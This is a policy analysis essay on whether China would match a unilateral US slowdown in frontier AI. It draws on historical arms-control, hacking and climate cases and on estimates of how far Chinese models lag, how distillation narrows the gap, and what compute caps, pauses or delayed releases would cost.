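China's refusal is also weaker evidence of bad intentions than the vote suggests. Its January 2007 test destroyed a satellite and left more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris, but nobody has publicly reported another Chinese test that destroyed a satellite. China may therefore have been willing to refrain from such tests but unwilling to promise this on American terms. The lack of a promise still matters to a rival, because China could resume testing without breaking its word.

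### The end of Chinese nuclear testing

China accepted a more demanding limit in 1996, when it agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had held its last test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the American moratorium and warned that he would prepare to resume testing if another country tested. China tested that October. Clinton kept the moratorium anyway, and China went on testing while governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

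China held its last announced nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium on testing from the next day. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The government said the moratorium was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece for the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary, repeats this explanation and adds that the moratorium suits a nuclear strategy of self-defence.

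Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, put more weight on pressure. France finished its nuclear tests in January 1996, which left China the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grants to China after a test in May 1995, and governments in Central Asia had protested about fallout from the test site near their borders. Opposing the test ban treaty would also have set China against almost every developing country, after it had called for disarmament for decades. After China signed, Japan opened talks on about $5.3 billion in loans and later restored the grants.

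China made the decision even though its nuclear weapons scientists and parts of its military had deep misgivings, because a ban would make it harder to modernise the arsenal. China was also far behind in test data when it stopped, having tested 45 times while the United States had tested more than 1,000 times. Gill and Medeiros describe the test ban as the first multilateral treaty in which China agreed to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions.

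The test ban is therefore the best precedent for a Chinese limit on frontier AI, but it does not show that China would match unilateral American restraint. China kept testing for almost four years after the last American test, and stopped only when it had completed its own series and no other country was still testing.

The United States now accuses China of breaking its commitment not to test nuclear weapons, which China denies. In February 2026 it released details of what it says was a secret Chinese test on 22 June 2020. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).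 Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, thought the weak signal from a single station could have come from a natural event. The test-ban organisation, which runs the station, said it could not identify the cause from these data.

American officials estimated the alleged explosion at 10 tons, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb. At a UN event in October, Yeaw argued that the treaty's monitoring system cannot enforce a ban on explosions of every size (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026)). A week earlier, the United States had set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons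 laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association. Neither country has ratified the treaty, which has not entered into force, so neither can demand an inspection under it.

The United States accuses China of setting off a nuclear explosion close to the smallest that instruments can identify. Even if the charge is true, China has held no large nuclear test in thirty years, and it has kept to the limit wherever other countries could easily have caught a violation.

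### What moved China on weapons exports

Evan Medeiros, who has served as a White House adviser on China, wrote a book about why China gradually came to support rules against the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles. *Reluctant Restraint*, the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book, reports his main conclusion that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in persuading China that proliferation was dangerous and in changing its actions. An article from the Center for American Progress quotes a blunter judgement that American "rewards and sanctions repeatedly led China to expand its commitments" and to comply with them.

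Chinese exports to Iran, which Gill and Medeiros describe, show how this worked. In October 1987 the United States stopped loosening its technology controls on China because China had sold Iran Silkworm anti-ship missiles. The following March, China gave private assurances that it would stop the sales, and the United States resumed loosening the controls. China then helped Iran build its own version of the missile.

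In the early 1990s China promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export rules shared by several governments, and the United States lifted sanctions in return. China probably never delivered the complete M-9 and M-11 missiles it had discussed with Iran. But it had not accepted the annex listing the components the regime controls, and Chinese companies reportedly went on to sell Iran gyroscopes, machine tools and test equipment without clearly breaking any promise Beijing had made.

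The United States got the most from China on nuclear trade. In October 1997 China promised in writing to give Iran no new nuclear assistance, and it cancelled a plant that could have helped Iran enrich uranium. In exchange, the United States put into effect a civil nuclear agreement that had been dormant since 1985. Chinese officials still called an earlier sale of two reactors "suspended", while the Americans said China had halted it.

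These bargains show that China could make its companies give up foreign sales when it wanted something from the United States. They do not count as reciprocity, because the United States did not limit its own exports in return. Their effect also depended heavily on their wording. Similarly, a cap on the size of an AI training run would do little if developers could split one large run into several that each fell under the cap.

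### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

President Obama used a similar mixture of threats and rewards against the theft of trade secrets. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama gave his government the power to impose sanctions for such thefts. In late August, a few weeks before Xi's state visit, the press reported that officials were preparing to use it. China sent its senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

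On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of business secrets over computer networks to help its own companies. The US government said it had never done this, so by its own account it gave up nothing. Only China was making a concession, which was perhaps framed as a mutual promise because that was easier to accept.

FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that network break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the military and the public exposure of Chinese hackers. The figures could also have fallen because attackers became better at hiding.

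In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing from companies in many countries. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping Washington satisfied.

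The agreement's terms made the argument almost impossible to settle. They allowed ordinary spying, so the same break-in could be permitted if a government kept the stolen files but forbidden if it passed them to a company. An outsider would have had to find out what happened to the files and why.

More recent disputes mostly fall outside the 2015 promise. Since 2023 American agencies have accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in power and water systems and of spying through telephone networks, neither of which is commercial theft. In September 2026 the US government also complained about the distillation of American AI models. It is doubtful whether the promise covers this, because companies do it, often through ordinary access to a model.

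### Climate promises after the American withdrawal

Climate policy provides the case that looks most like China matching Western restraint. In Beijing on 12 November 2014, Obama announced that the United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. Xi announced that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that about a fifth of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. The joint announcement helped bring about the Paris Agreement a year later.

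President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020. China stayed in, and six weeks before the United States left, Xi strengthened his promise, saying that China's emissions would peak before 2030 and that it would become carbon neutral before 2060. The United States rejoined under Biden and left again in January 2026. By then Xi had also promised to cut China's emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035.

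China's actions have been less impressive. Its carbon dioxide emissions rose by nearly a fifth between 2017 and 2023. In 2024 it began building more coal-fired power capacity than in any year since 2015, according to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor. This did not break its promise that emissions would peak around 2030. Emissions were roughly flat in 2024 and 2025, largely because China was installing solar and wind power so quickly. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that American emissions in 2024 were about 20% below their 2005 level, which left the United States well short of its 2025 target.

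China's conduct on climate after 2017 shows that it can keep a commitment when the United States abandons one. But this is poor evidence that China would match Western restraint, because China hardly changed course when the United States did. It had its own reasons to continue, including polluted cities, dependence on imported oil and an industry that sells solar panels, batteries and electric cars to the world.

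The 2014 targets were also different for each country. The United States had to start cutting emissions at once, while China could let its emissions grow for up to sixteen years because it was poorer and emitted less per person. An equivalent limit on AI would slow American developers while Chinese developers caught up. Beijing might find that attractive, but it is the outcome Bessent and Johnson fear.

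### The nuclear talks that China suspended

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for talks on nuclear arms control. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry said there would be no second round for now. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that he said China would keep talking only if the United States respected its "core interests". Washington had approved four arms packages for Taiwan since the November meeting, worth just over $1 billion, and Congress had added $2 billion in military financing.

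Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, notes that Lin also mentioned a wider loss of trust. The Americans had wanted to learn more about China's growing arsenal, and one official complained that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese apparently saw no sign that the United States would stop treating them as a strategic competitor, which is what they had wanted from the talks. Kulacki thinks unofficial talks in Shanghai four months later probably confirmed their pessimism.

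Beijing's suspension of arms control talks shows that it will give up such talks to punish the United States over another issue. It also suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, but it kept its climate targets and resumed the talks a few months later. The arms control suspension was not a refusal to match American restraint, because Washington had offered more talks, not a limit on weapons.

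Many American officials think that China's reluctance to accept nuclear limits has deeper causes than Taiwan. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes officials from both the Obama and the first Trump administrations who considered Beijing uninterested in such limits, and also says that China stayed reluctant even as the gap with the United States narrowed. China has also changed its conditions for joining negotiations. Gill and Medeiros recount that in the early 1980s Beijing said it would consider joining once the Americans and Soviets had halved their arsenals, but by 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts instead. Both arsenals have since shrunk by far more than half, and China has still not joined.

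China became somewhat more open to nuclear talks in 2026. In February its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, ruled out joining new negotiations with the United States and Russia at that stage (Newsmax's *Official: US Meets With Russia, China on Nuclear Pact* (2026)). But on 19 November the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, though their statement set no limits. Xi called for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons and, in remarks published beforehand, left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

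That morning Trump had told Fox News that China was willing to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. "It's a hard thing to do for me," he said. If he described the exchange accurately, China made a conditional offer and the United States hesitated. The terms were not obviously absurd, because the United States would still have had nearly three times as many warheads as China after the cut. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimated that at the start of 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China about 600. However, Trump's remark is the only public account of the offer, and Beijing has not confirmed it.

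### The five cases compared

| | Anti-satellite tests | Nuclear tests | Commercial hacking | Climate | Nuclear talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first? | United States | Soviet Union, then Britain and the United States | United States, with threats | Both together | United States, by proposing more talks |
| Was the offer conditional? | No | Loosely; Clinton did not act on his warning | Yes, in effect; sanctions were the alternative | No; each country set its own target | China set conditions for further talks |
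| Could others observe compliance? | Yes, from debris | Yes, except for very small tests | Poorly | Mostly, after a delay | There was no limit to observe |
| Was China behind? | Not clearly; it had shown the same ability | Yes, far behind | Yes, in much commercial technology | Yes, in wealth per person | Yes, in warheads |
| What else was at stake? | A rival draft treaty and ties with Russia | Japanese aid and standing among developing countries | Sanctions and a state visit | Clean air, energy security and exports | Taiwan and American competition with China |
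| What did China do? | Voted against | Stopped after its last test | Agreed; later compliance disputed | Stayed and strengthened its targets | Suspended the talks |

Isolation seems to explain better than a technological lag why China accepted the nuclear test ban in 1996 but refused the anti-satellite pledge in 2022. In 1996 China was the last country still testing, whereas in 2022 Russia voted with it and India abstained. A lag does not explain the refusal, because China was far behind in testing when it accepted the ban but had shown the same anti-satellite ability as the United States when it refused the pledge. Nor does difficulty in observing violations, since anyone with the right instruments can see a destroyed satellite.

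### What carries over to AI

The test ban suggests that China would feel more pressure to accept an AI limit if most other countries with advanced AI had already accepted one. It now feels almost none, because the United States refuses to slow down. An American slowdown alone would not isolate China if companies elsewhere carried on. A common limit among the United States, its allies and the developing countries whose support China seeks would come closer to the conditions China faced over the test ban in 1996.

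Disputes outside AI could also interrupt negotiations, as disputes over Taiwan interrupted the nuclear and climate talks. Chip controls are an obvious possible cause, since Beijing already sees them as a way to keep China behind. In 2022 China cancelled the climate meetings but kept its climate targets, so an agreement whose limits continued when meetings stopped would be safer than one that needed constant political contact.

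The climate case is less encouraging when applied to AI. China kept its climate promises largely because clean energy served its economy, while a cap on frontier AI training would work against goals in its five-year plan. China would need another reason to accept the cap, such as fear of losing control of AI, relief from export controls or confidence that the United States was giving up about as much.

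AI also differs from nuclear testing in how long the United States could wait for China to follow. The United States could wait almost four years for China to stop nuclear testing because it kept the knowledge from its more than 1,000 tests. If American AI developers worked at half speed for that long while China carried on, they would lose nearly two years, which is several times their lead. An American government that expected China to respond as slowly as it did in the 1990s would have to make its slowdown conditional or very short.

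AI is also harder to define than a nuclear explosion. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence and strategy website, says that because AI has both civilian and military uses, cheating is harder to detect and governments are less willing to reveal what they have. In 1996 the nuclear powers knew fairly well what they were giving up, whereas the analysis says great powers are reluctant to accept limits on AI while they are unsure what military advantages it will bring.

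One difference between AI and the earlier cases makes Chinese reciprocity more likely. Washington gave up little when it stopped destroying satellites and, by its own account, nothing when it promised not to steal trade secrets. If it slowed its leading AI companies, it would be giving up something it badly wants, and Beijing would have more reason to believe that the United States was serious. China has rarely had to respond to American restraint of that kind, and its response to promises that required little sacrifice is a poor guide to what it would do.

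### Why the cases do not give a rate of reciprocation

The number of cases in which China matched the United States depends on the definition of a match, so the share is not a reliable estimate of the probability that China would do so on AI. If making the promise that Washington wanted is enough, China matched in three of the five cases: nuclear tests, hacking and climate. If China must have given up something it was doing because others had given it up, and then kept its word for years, only nuclear tests qualify, and the United States disputes even that. If conduct matters more than promises, the anti-satellite case looks favourable too.

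Five cases are too few to show how often China matches restraint, even if everyone agreed on what counts as a match. If the cases were a random sample and two counted as matches, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 85%. But they are well-known episodes chosen to include both successes and failures, so the share of matches partly reflects that choice. China's record would look better if the list included the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997, and worse if it included the American and Soviet negotiations on cutting nuclear arsenals, which it declined to join.

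The cases also influenced one another. Obama and Xi negotiated the climate and hacking agreements within eleven months, when both wanted a stable relationship, and the dispute over Taiwan stopped two sets of talks within two years. Treating the cases as independent would give these shared political conditions too much weight. The United States also did not offer in any of the five cases to slow a technology that both governments were counting on for economic growth and military power.

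## What Chinese AI would do if only the United States slowed

If the United States slowed down, Chinese AI might slow too, even against Beijing's wishes, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models. This would be relevant to the fear that a Western slowdown would hand China the lead, though it would not be reciprocity.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. The comparison fails if the boat stops, because some of China's progress is homegrown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish homegrown capabilities, which come from China's own chips, talent and data, from US-derived capabilities, which come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material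 and espionage. They argue that anyone planning a slowdown needs to know how large the gap between American and Chinese AI would become, which depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown.

### How far behind China is now

The usual estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months comes from Epoch AI, which combines test results into a single index of capability. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. The seven-month figure is an average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months in data through December 2025.

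Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the ChinaTalk analysis adds two months to the American lead. The two-month figure is a personal estimate.

Several figures from 2026 are lower. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open and closed models since January 2026. But these figures compare open models with closed ones, so they don't isolate the gap between China and the United States.

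Moonshot said its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. In an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cited a joint American and British government assessment that put the model closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The gap may have widened since then. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could reach nine months if American companies kept making distillation harder.

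### How 16 times the computing power becomes a lead of seven months

The December 2026 ChinaTalk estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves about 6.5 months, close to the seven Epoch measured.

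Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage is worth about 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports the institute's finding that distillation helps Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months, so the figures are consistent, but they aren't independent because 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk both took them from the same institute.

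The estimate for distillation is the weakest step. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind it, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, useful but scarce. Hindustan Times reports that in one such experiment, DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. This shows that copying a stronger model can work very well. But DeepSeek was copying its own model, so the result does not measure how much Chinese companies have gained from American ones. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

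The ChinaTalk analysis suggests that the true benefit is larger and calls it drafting, after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, but a trailing company can also wait a few months and buy the practice tasks that American laboratories used to train their models, at a much lower price. It can also copy methods that Americans have already shown to work, or steal their secrets.

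The conversion from computing power to months is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage is worth roughly 14 to 29 months. If Chinese models are only seven months behind, drafting or greater efficiency must be closing half to three-quarters of that gap.

### What limits on American computing power would cost

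Advocates of pacing often propose limiting the inputs to American models, such as computing power. Each doubling of computing power adds the same amount to a company's lead, so a company that gives up half its computing power loses much less than half of the lead it gained from that power. The table applies the 3.25 months per doubling to such a cut. The fourth column assumes that drafting always recovers half of China's disadvantage, and the fifth that it always recovers 6.5 months.

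| Computing power American companies keep | Advantage over China | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The fourth column is more plausible for large cuts, because a Chinese company gains less by copying a model that is only slightly better than its own. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on inputs would erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it.

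A permanent ceiling would reduce the American lead more than a single cut. If American companies stayed at today's level while Chinese companies kept adding chips, the Chinese companies would catch up after doubling their supply four times. The table is also little help in judging limits on using AI to automate AI research, another proposal that ChinaTalk considers. The 13-month figure comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI is now speeding up research, a country that gave up automation while its rival did not could lose its lead faster.

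### What a slower pace would cost

If American developers progressed at half speed for a year, they would lose about six months of their 6.5-month lead. But this assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed with less to copy.

Suppose instead that China's own resources would leave it 13 months behind and that drafting closes half of that distance. Measured in months of normal American progress, China would start at 0 without drafting and the United States at 13. Drafting would put China at 6.5. After a year at half speed, the United States would be at 19. China would be at 12 on its own, and drafting would take it halfway from there to 19, which is 15.5. The American lead would have shrunk from 6.5 months to 3.5. Chinese AI would have advanced nine months in the year instead of twelve, although nobody in Beijing had chosen to slow it.

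In this model, the United States keeps some lead if it gives up less than 13 months of progress, because China can overtake it only with its own resources. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption | Lead now | After a year at half speed | After a full year's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months without drafting, half recovered | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Epoch's seven months plus two of unreleased American progress, with drafting recovering 6.5 of 15.5 months | 9 months | 5.5 months | 2 months |
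| Drafting recovers a quarter | 7 months | 2.5 months | China ahead by 2.7 |
| Drafting recovers half, but the gap is now only four months | 4 months | 1 month | China ahead by 4 |
| Drafting recovers nothing | 7 months | 1 month | China ahead by 5 |
| China keeps all it has copied and advances from there at full speed | 6.5 months | 0.5 months | China ahead by 5.5 |

The United States would stay ahead in every row after a year at half speed, but sometimes by so little that an error of a month or two would reverse the result. It would lose its lead in most rows if it paused for a year. These calculations therefore support moderate pacing much better than stopping.

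The last row depends on how long copied progress lasts. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains from an American model, others can freely distil from the Chinese one. Those gains would not disappear if American companies slowed down. But Chinese companies would still need enough chips to improve on what they had copied, and the row is based on the assumption that they could do this as fast as if they had reached that level themselves. The outcome is likely to fall between the first row and the last.

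### What delayed releases would do

Longer safety testing before release is not pacing, but it would leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

In an example from ChinaTalk, Chinese developers gain about six months by drafting, or learning from the models American companies release, and those companies then hold their models back for six months longer. Chinese developers would go about six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' public models might hardly change. But the gap between Chinese models and the best ones inside American companies would grow.

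The effect is smaller if drafting closes only half the distance to the newest public model. In the earlier example, the Americans would still be at 13 internally, but their public models would be at 7, so Chinese developers would reach 3.5 instead of 6.5. They would be 3.5 months behind the public American models, which is closer than before, but 9.5 months behind the private ones, which is further. A politician who looked only at public models would think China was catching up.

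Longer delays would also reduce American companies' sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of that revenue would go to Chinese competitors. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* criticizes people in Washington for talking as if all Chinese labs distilled American models, when the accusations it discusses concerned three. By September, Anthropic was accusing five companies. A delay would do less harm to developers that rely less on distillation.

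### The case that China would catch up

The best case for Bessent's prediction starts with the possibility that copying American models may matter less than the Institute for Progress thinks. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that copying gives a model a cheap start in learning to reason but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. If so, Chinese developers would keep most of their speed even without access to American models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined what three Chinese companies had reportedly used Claude for and found the impact very mixed, though nobody outside the companies knows how much other use went unnoticed. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture.

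If distillation adds little, something else has to explain how Chinese companies stay within seven months with a sixteenth of the computing power. They might use it more efficiently, and DeepSeek has made important innovations in efficiency. ChinaTalk doubts this explanation, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI also doubts that ideas spreading from the leaders are enough to close a large gap in computing power. But these doubts weaken the whole calculation as well as the case for China, because computing power may matter less for the lead than it used to. If so, the 13-month estimate is too high.

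Another part of the case is that China may be catching up fastest in coding by AI agents, the area that matters most. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, but when an AI agent writes software, the customer can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese developer can collect those actions, check the code by running it, and train a model on what works. Anthropic reported in February that about 13 million of 16 million Chinese exchanges with Claude came from a campaign by the company MiniMax that focused on this kind of coding. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese models have learned most from American ones in this area and are closest to matching them there.

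A model that codes well can help to build its successor. If American companies agreed not to automate AI research and Chinese companies did automate it, a Chinese company could start a few months behind and still overtake them, because its progress would speed up as its models improved. None of the calculations above account for this, which is the strongest reason to doubt them, especially for a slowdown longer than a year.

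China could also use its chips better. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, and many Nvidia H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, is keeping them out of the mainland. An American slowdown would give the government more reason to let the H200s in, or to assign most of the country's chips to a single project.

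Some leading Chinese developers have been less confident. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who ran Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could catch up in that time but said it lacked advanced chipmaking machines. These forecasts assumed that American companies would keep advancing, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if those companies slowed.

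AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a fictional scenario in which a lack of chips keeps China three to six months behind the United States through 2028, even though China steals American secrets and models. Forecasters wrote the scenario rather than deriving it from an exercise in which people played the two governments. It explains why China might fail to catch up, but it isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders would choose.

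### The Chinese delays of November 2026

Some Chinese developers slowed down involuntarily at the end of 2026. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One source told Reuters that the delay was partly due to better American protection against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

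A new American rule threatened that access. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combination of this rule and the measures against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term. Tencent's president told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow.

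These measures affect different stages of AI development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that less distillation would soon slow updates to existing models, while less computing power would mainly hurt the big training runs behind flagship releases. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips could sustain such runs.

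Losing remote access to computing power abroad may widen the gap only modestly. According to Mint, the Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost the remote share and replaced none of it, the American advantage in computing power would grow from 16 times to about 21 times, which would add a little over a month to the lead before drafting. Losing both would add almost three months. Moonshot could suffer much more than the country as a whole because it rents most of its computing power abroad.

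Measures against distillation could have a larger effect if they last. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. If drafting stopped entirely, the gap would move towards 13 months even with American companies at full speed. So if Chinese releases were late in 2027 during an American slowdown, observers could easily mistake the effect of chip controls and blocked accounts for Chinese restraint.

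Export controls and action against distillation give the United States more room to slow down alone, but they also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. The Global Times editors objected to this combination in September.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

People in Washington told Qian they would be more comfortable with pacing if export controls and measures against distillation first put the United States further ahead. She doubts any lead would make them comfortable, because the lead they have in mind depends on fear as well as measured capability. Some ways to extend the lead, such as using AI to speed up AI research, are also among the things a slowdown is meant to restrain.

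Qian writes that people who see Chinese models trailing on tests look for a hidden advantage elsewhere, such as talented researchers returning to China or the country's enormous supply of data. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. On data, Qian replies that Chinese and American companies mostly train on the same, largely Western internet, and that Chinese companies still buy much of the specialised data behind recent progress.

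Political arguments about the gap give her some support. David Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". When Kimi K3 appeared, he cited it as further evidence that America should not slow itself down with excessive regulation. Yet 80,000 Hours notes that as White House AI czar he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every month counts.

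Still, wanting a larger lead as a margin for error can be rational, because officials may not know which of the table's assumptions are right. Depending on the assumptions, a year's pause would leave the United States anywhere from two months ahead of China to more than five months behind.

One can name a margin, however. If drafting recovers half of China's disadvantage and the government wants to be at least three months ahead after a year at half speed, it needs to start with a lead that would be 12 months without drafting. The Institute for Progress's figures put that lead at 13 months already. Someone who rejects that number could say which assumption is wrong and what evidence would change their mind. Merely asking for a larger lead doesn't specify when they would slow down.

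### The company pauses of August and September 2026

In August and September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, while Chinese developers kept releasing models. This was a poor test of whether China would reciprocate unilateral restraint, because the pauses were brief and partial, and the companies made them for internal reasons and asked nothing of China.

Chinese companies had little opportunity to respond. A model released in September depends on training decisions made months earlier. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July and usually leaves six months between major releases, so a pause of a few weeks could begin and end before it had another major model to hold back.

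Beijing had even less reason to treat the pauses as American policy, because two companies had chosen them, and in September Trump was calling fears about AI a hoax and promising to win. Even a Chinese government that would gladly match a binding American limit could reasonably have ignored the pauses.

The official in the earlier example sees a 30% chance that China is willing. If a willing government would let its companies carry on 97% of the time in these circumstances and an unwilling one 99%, seeing them carry on would lower that estimate by less than half a percentage point. Bessent can fairly say that Chinese companies did not volunteer to stop. The episode does not show what they or Beijing would have done if the United States had announced a limit, kept to it for long enough to matter and asked China to accept the same one.

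The pauses are also a poor test of drafting. Testing whether Chinese AI slows when it has less to copy would require American models to improve more slowly for longer than Chinese developers need to catch up with the latest one, which is at least several months. By late November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index of model performance, while the best Chinese model scored 47. Chinese developers therefore still had plenty of American progress to learn from, if they could get access to it.

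## What a test offer would contain and why none is on record

Neither government is publicly known to have offered the other a defined limit on frontier AI. Either could have done so in private, as China may have done in Shenzhen with a limit on nuclear warheads. But the ideas on AI that have become public are too imprecise for the other side to accept or refuse.

### The closest either side has come

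On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "super intelligence" might be "too super" and that the two of them would "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was still a change of position, because before Xi's visit in September he had said he expected no moves towards guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

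Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A cap on frontier training could easily be such a rule, because AI companies' valuations depend partly on investors expecting better models.

The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced the same day is hardly more precise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it will work.

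Two other ideas came up before the September summit. Reuters reported that Washington had floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the talks. According to the Center for American Progress, the Chinese proposal included "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Regulating capabilities could mean stopping a company from training a model, so this proposal was closer to a limit than the American one. But it named no threshold and described regulation only as "possible", so it did not commit Beijing to regulating anything.

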